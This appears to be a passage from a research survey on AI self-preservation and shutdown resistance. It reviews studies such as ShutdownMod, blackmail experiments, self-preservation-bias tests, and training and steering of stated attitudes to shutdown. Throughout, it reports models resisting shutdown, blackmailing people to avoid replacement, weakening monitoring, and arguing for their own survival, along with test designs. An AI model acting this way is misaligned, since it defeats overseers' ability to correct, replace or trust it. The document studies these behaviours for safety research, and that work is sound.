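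*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers newer models and more realistic work. It inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session of software work and records what the model does next. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from its operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate of non-compliance for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

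Some of the resistance seems to have been caution about who was asking. Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate of resistance on the second set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, but it stopped for only 1 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of the genuine requests, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes.

Unfinished work also seems to matter. Models complied most often when they were told that the task had been canceled, which left them nothing to finish. When they did not comply, they often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, though these stated reasons may not be the real ones. The tests cover only what a model does after a request arrives, not whether it would try to prevent one.

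### Resisting a replacement with the same goals

A model's unfinished work is a weaker explanation for resisting shutdown when a capable replacement is ready to take over. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic placed sixteen models in a simulated company where an employee planned to shut the model down. According to Mao, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs when it had no ethical way to prevent the shutdown. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted a further result that most of the models still blackmailed someone when they had no assigned goal and their replacement had the same goals and performed better.

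An agent that cares only about its task would not resist such a replacement, so the result looks like evidence that the models valued their own existence. But they may also have resisted for the sake of the work. Some wrote that they did not believe the description of the replacement, and others reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company. The researchers suspected a combination of these causes and an inherent desire for self-preservation.

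Later training has made blackmail rarer. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a May 2026 study in which Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of runs, and more recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Chin also notes that in the 2025 experiment Claude blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, so a low rate is less reassuring if the model recognizes the test.

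Agents can also weaken oversight when there is no evidence that they want to survive. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission and weakened the company's monitoring of them.

### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because training may have taught it to answer no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They gave a model test scores for the system a company was using and for a slightly better challenger, told the model that it was the current system, and asked whether the company should switch. Then they told it that it was the challenger and asked again with the same scores. A model shows self-preservation bias if it recommends keeping the current system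 when told it is that system, but replacing that system when told it is the challenger.

To see why this works, suppose the translating agent must recommend which of two programs should translate the next document. The current program would finish 100 pages and the challenger 110. An agent that cares only about pages recommends the challenger, whichever of the two it is. An agent that adds a bonus of 15 for its own running rejects the challenger when it is the current program, because it values staying at 115. When it is the challenger, it values taking over at 125, so it recommends the switch. A general caution about switching would not produce this reversal, because it would affect both answers equally. If the challenger could finish 120 pages, the agent would recommend it in either role.

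In work posted in April 2026, Migliarini and colleagues ran 1,000 such scenarios on 23 models. The share of scenarios with a reversal ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning. As with the translating agent, reversals became rarer as the challenger's advantage grew.

A language model might argue for whichever side it is assigned without caring about either, as a debater can. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to judge the upgrade as an outsider. Models tended to agree with their neutral judgment when they were the challenger. Those with the highest rates departed from it mainly when they were the system facing replacement. This suggests resistance to replacement more than enthusiasm for any assigned role, although a model could still be acting out how it expects a threatened system to behave.

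The rate also depended on how the prompt described the successor. When the prompt called the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same model with further training), the rate for Qwen3-30B fell from 76.6% to 67.9%. For the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, though that version's results varied a lot between runs. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in identity. If so, a model might care less about continuing to run than about the survival of something like itself. But a model might also accept a fine-tuned version because it seems easier to install, a reason unrelated to survival.

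A low rate does not establish attitudinal indifference either. In a test that used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any challenger replace it, including some with lower scores. A model that steps aside for a weaker one may value its own operation at less than what that operation contributes to the goal. If so, it does not satisfy Mao's equation.

These tests provide no evidence about utility indifference, because the model only makes a recommendation and cannot affect how likely a shutdown command is.

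### What models write about their own ending

In June 2026, Mao examined stated attitudes by asking six models to describe themselves and their purpose, and scoring 100 answers from each. One score counted explicit phrases about protecting the model's goals or continuing its mission. Another measured how close each answer's overall meaning was to a set of texts about wanting to persist and grow, using a program that compares texts by meaning.

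| Model | Answers with explicit phrases | Closeness in meaning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0% | 0.83–0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 | 8% | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 0.83 |

The Claude models never used the phrases, but their answers were closer in meaning to the texts about persisting than GPT-4o's were. Mao notes that we would expect this if training had removed the words but left the preference. However, the comparison of meanings counts any talk of purpose as similar to those texts, and the prompt asked about purpose.

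Mao also told Claude Opus 4.7 that it would cease to exist in a year and have no successor. Its answers contained no self-protective phrases, and in several of them it said that there was nobody who would lose anything. An indifferent model might answer this way, but so might a model that had read Anthropic's public statements about retiring its models, which Mao thinks Opus 4.7 probably did in training.

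Mao then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 texts about accepting impermanence, most written by GPT-4o and the rest adapted from Montaigne's essays. All five of his measures moved in the intended direction. For example, on a scale where lower numbers mean less attention to the future, the model's score fell from 0.728 to 0.567. Training the model instead on 500 texts about wanting to continue raised the score slightly, from 0.728 to 0.746.

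The experiment shows that a model can learn to write as if it were indifferent. Many of the training texts came from a prompt that asked for indifference to future versions, and the trained model described itself as indifferent to them. Mao does not claim that the training changed what the model prefers. Similarly, a programmer could make the translating agent print "I do not mind stopping" without changing its bonus of 15.

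### Has training removed an aversion or only hidden it?

Mao worries that if training has only suppressed a model's preference for continuing to operate, a more capable model would act on that preference in ways that are harder to notice, such as making itself difficult to replace. He concedes that no test of a model's outputs can distinguish a suppressed preference from an absent one. But he lists findings that would be evidence against real indifference: self-protective language in response to prompts designed to provoke it, signs inside the model that it values continuing to operate, and a tendency to choose actions that prolong its operation.

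A method from November 2026 can reveal some of what a model's ordinary outputs don't show. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a model to argue against its own shutdown only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They also trained a control model without this behavior. They could not tell the two models apart using ten kinds of prompt designed to bring out hidden behavior.

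They then trained both models on 450 examples of openly arguing against shutdown, while allowing only 5% of the models' parameters to change. The model with the hidden behavior learned to argue against shutdown faster and more fully. Neither model learned anything when too few parameters could change, and the difference between them disappeared when too many could.

The method could help to detect a suppressed aversion to shutdown, because a model that already tends to argue for its survival should need less training to do so openly. But Kane and colleagues had put the behavior into the model themselves, and they detected a habit of arguing, which a model could have without valuing its survival. They also have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

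A model can argue against shutdown for reasons other than a preference to keep running. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find small, ordinary-looking training sets that change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Of 64 sets examined closely in November 2026, 67% made a model more likely to resist shutdown in its answers, including sets that the search had chosen for other effects. Ye and colleagues believe that the training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously met with disclaimers or stock refusals. The new answers could reveal a preference that the disclaimers had hidden, but they could equally be what a model writes about shutdown after learning from human stories about machines.

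### Changing the answers by training and steering

Training can easily change a model's stated attitude to shutdown. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They tested it in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The model argued for its survival most strongly when the training answers gave explicit first-person reasons, such as the loss of unfinished work and of what it had learned about its users. In one conversation, it played a university help-desk assistant. The user kept asking for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available during an account migration.

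Further training can also undo attitudes that earlier training instilled. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a larger Qwen model whose training encouraged it to see things in terms of impermanence. This training reduced self-interested misbehavior in tests, but further training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the improvement while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer who has trained a model to accept shutdown would therefore need to retest it after every later round of training.

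Expressions of feeling are just as easy to produce. *When AI Says It Feels*, a paper from June 2026, describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text claiming to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, although the training text had not mentioned it, and the effect was largest in GPT-4.1. This links claims of consciousness to claims of sadness in what models write, but it doesn't show that any model felt sad.

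Researchers can also shift a model's answers without retraining it, by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried this on a very small model that had to choose between stopping and continuing. He calculated which change in its activity would most favor stopping, and applied that change only when the scenario involved shutdown and the model would otherwise have chosen to continue. This changed the answer in only two of 96 new shutdown scenarios, and in each of those only when the options came in one particular order. It changed no answers in 96 scenarios unrelated to shutdown. Davaripour draws no conclusion about the model's motives.

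### Tests that would separate the properties

None of these experiments varies what a model would gain or lose by resisting in a way that could separate the two kinds of indifference. A better test would give a model a long task with a countable output, such as pages, and let it give up some output to change what happens to it. Testers could then vary four things:

- **The replacement.** If a model still gives up pages to block a shutdown command when an equally good program would take over, the task does not explain its resistance. Testers should let it check the replacement's record, because the models in the blackmail experiment often doubted what they had read. They should also put another program under threat in some runs, to see whether the model protects only itself.
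- **The kind of stoppage.** A power failure and a command can have the same probability and stop the same amount of work. A model that cares only about the task should give up as many pages to prevent one as the other. An agent with balanced utilities would act only against the power failure, just as the translating agent guarded against a burst pipe but left its button alone.
- **The cost of repairing the shutdown switch.** Testers could raise the price of a repair from a hundredth of a page to several pages and note where the model stops paying. An agent with the correction term would not pay even the lowest price.
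- **The chance of a command.** An agent with balanced utilities would postpone useful work until the afternoon however likely a noon command was, as the translating agent did when it waited for a better dictionary.

The table shows what four simple agents would do, assuming that resisting and repairing take little effort, that a command carries no information about the work, and that a replacement is available only in the first row.

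| Test | Cares only about the task | Also values its own running | Has balanced utilities | Cares about the task and values human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a command although an equally good replacement is ready | No | Yes | No | No |
| Acts against a power failure but not a command | No, acts against both | No, acts against both | Yes | Yes |
| Gives up pages to repair the switch | No | No | No | Yes |
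| Plans for a likely command | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two tests are the most useful for telling balanced utilities from a respect for human control, since an agent with either would leave the button alone. A model that only follows explicit instructions might also neglect the switch, but it would still plan for a command it expected. Testers would have to tell the model that it may repair the switch, or it might not do so because it thinks the job is someone else's.

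Real models will not fit any column perfectly. They may misjudge probabilities or choose differently when the wording changes, so testers would need many versions of each scenario. Testers would also have to make the scenarios believable. *ShutdownMod* asked two other models to estimate how likely its transcripts were to come from a test. Their average estimate was about 95% or higher for the two sets of programming tasks. For the developer conversations it was 79%, close to their average for transcripts of real use. For future work, the paper proposes putting the shutdown mechanism inside the model's working environment, where the model could tamper with it. The same environment could include a failing switch and a replacement of known quality.

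Developers would have to keep these tests out of training. Migliarini and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on their own test would hide the bias without removing its cause.
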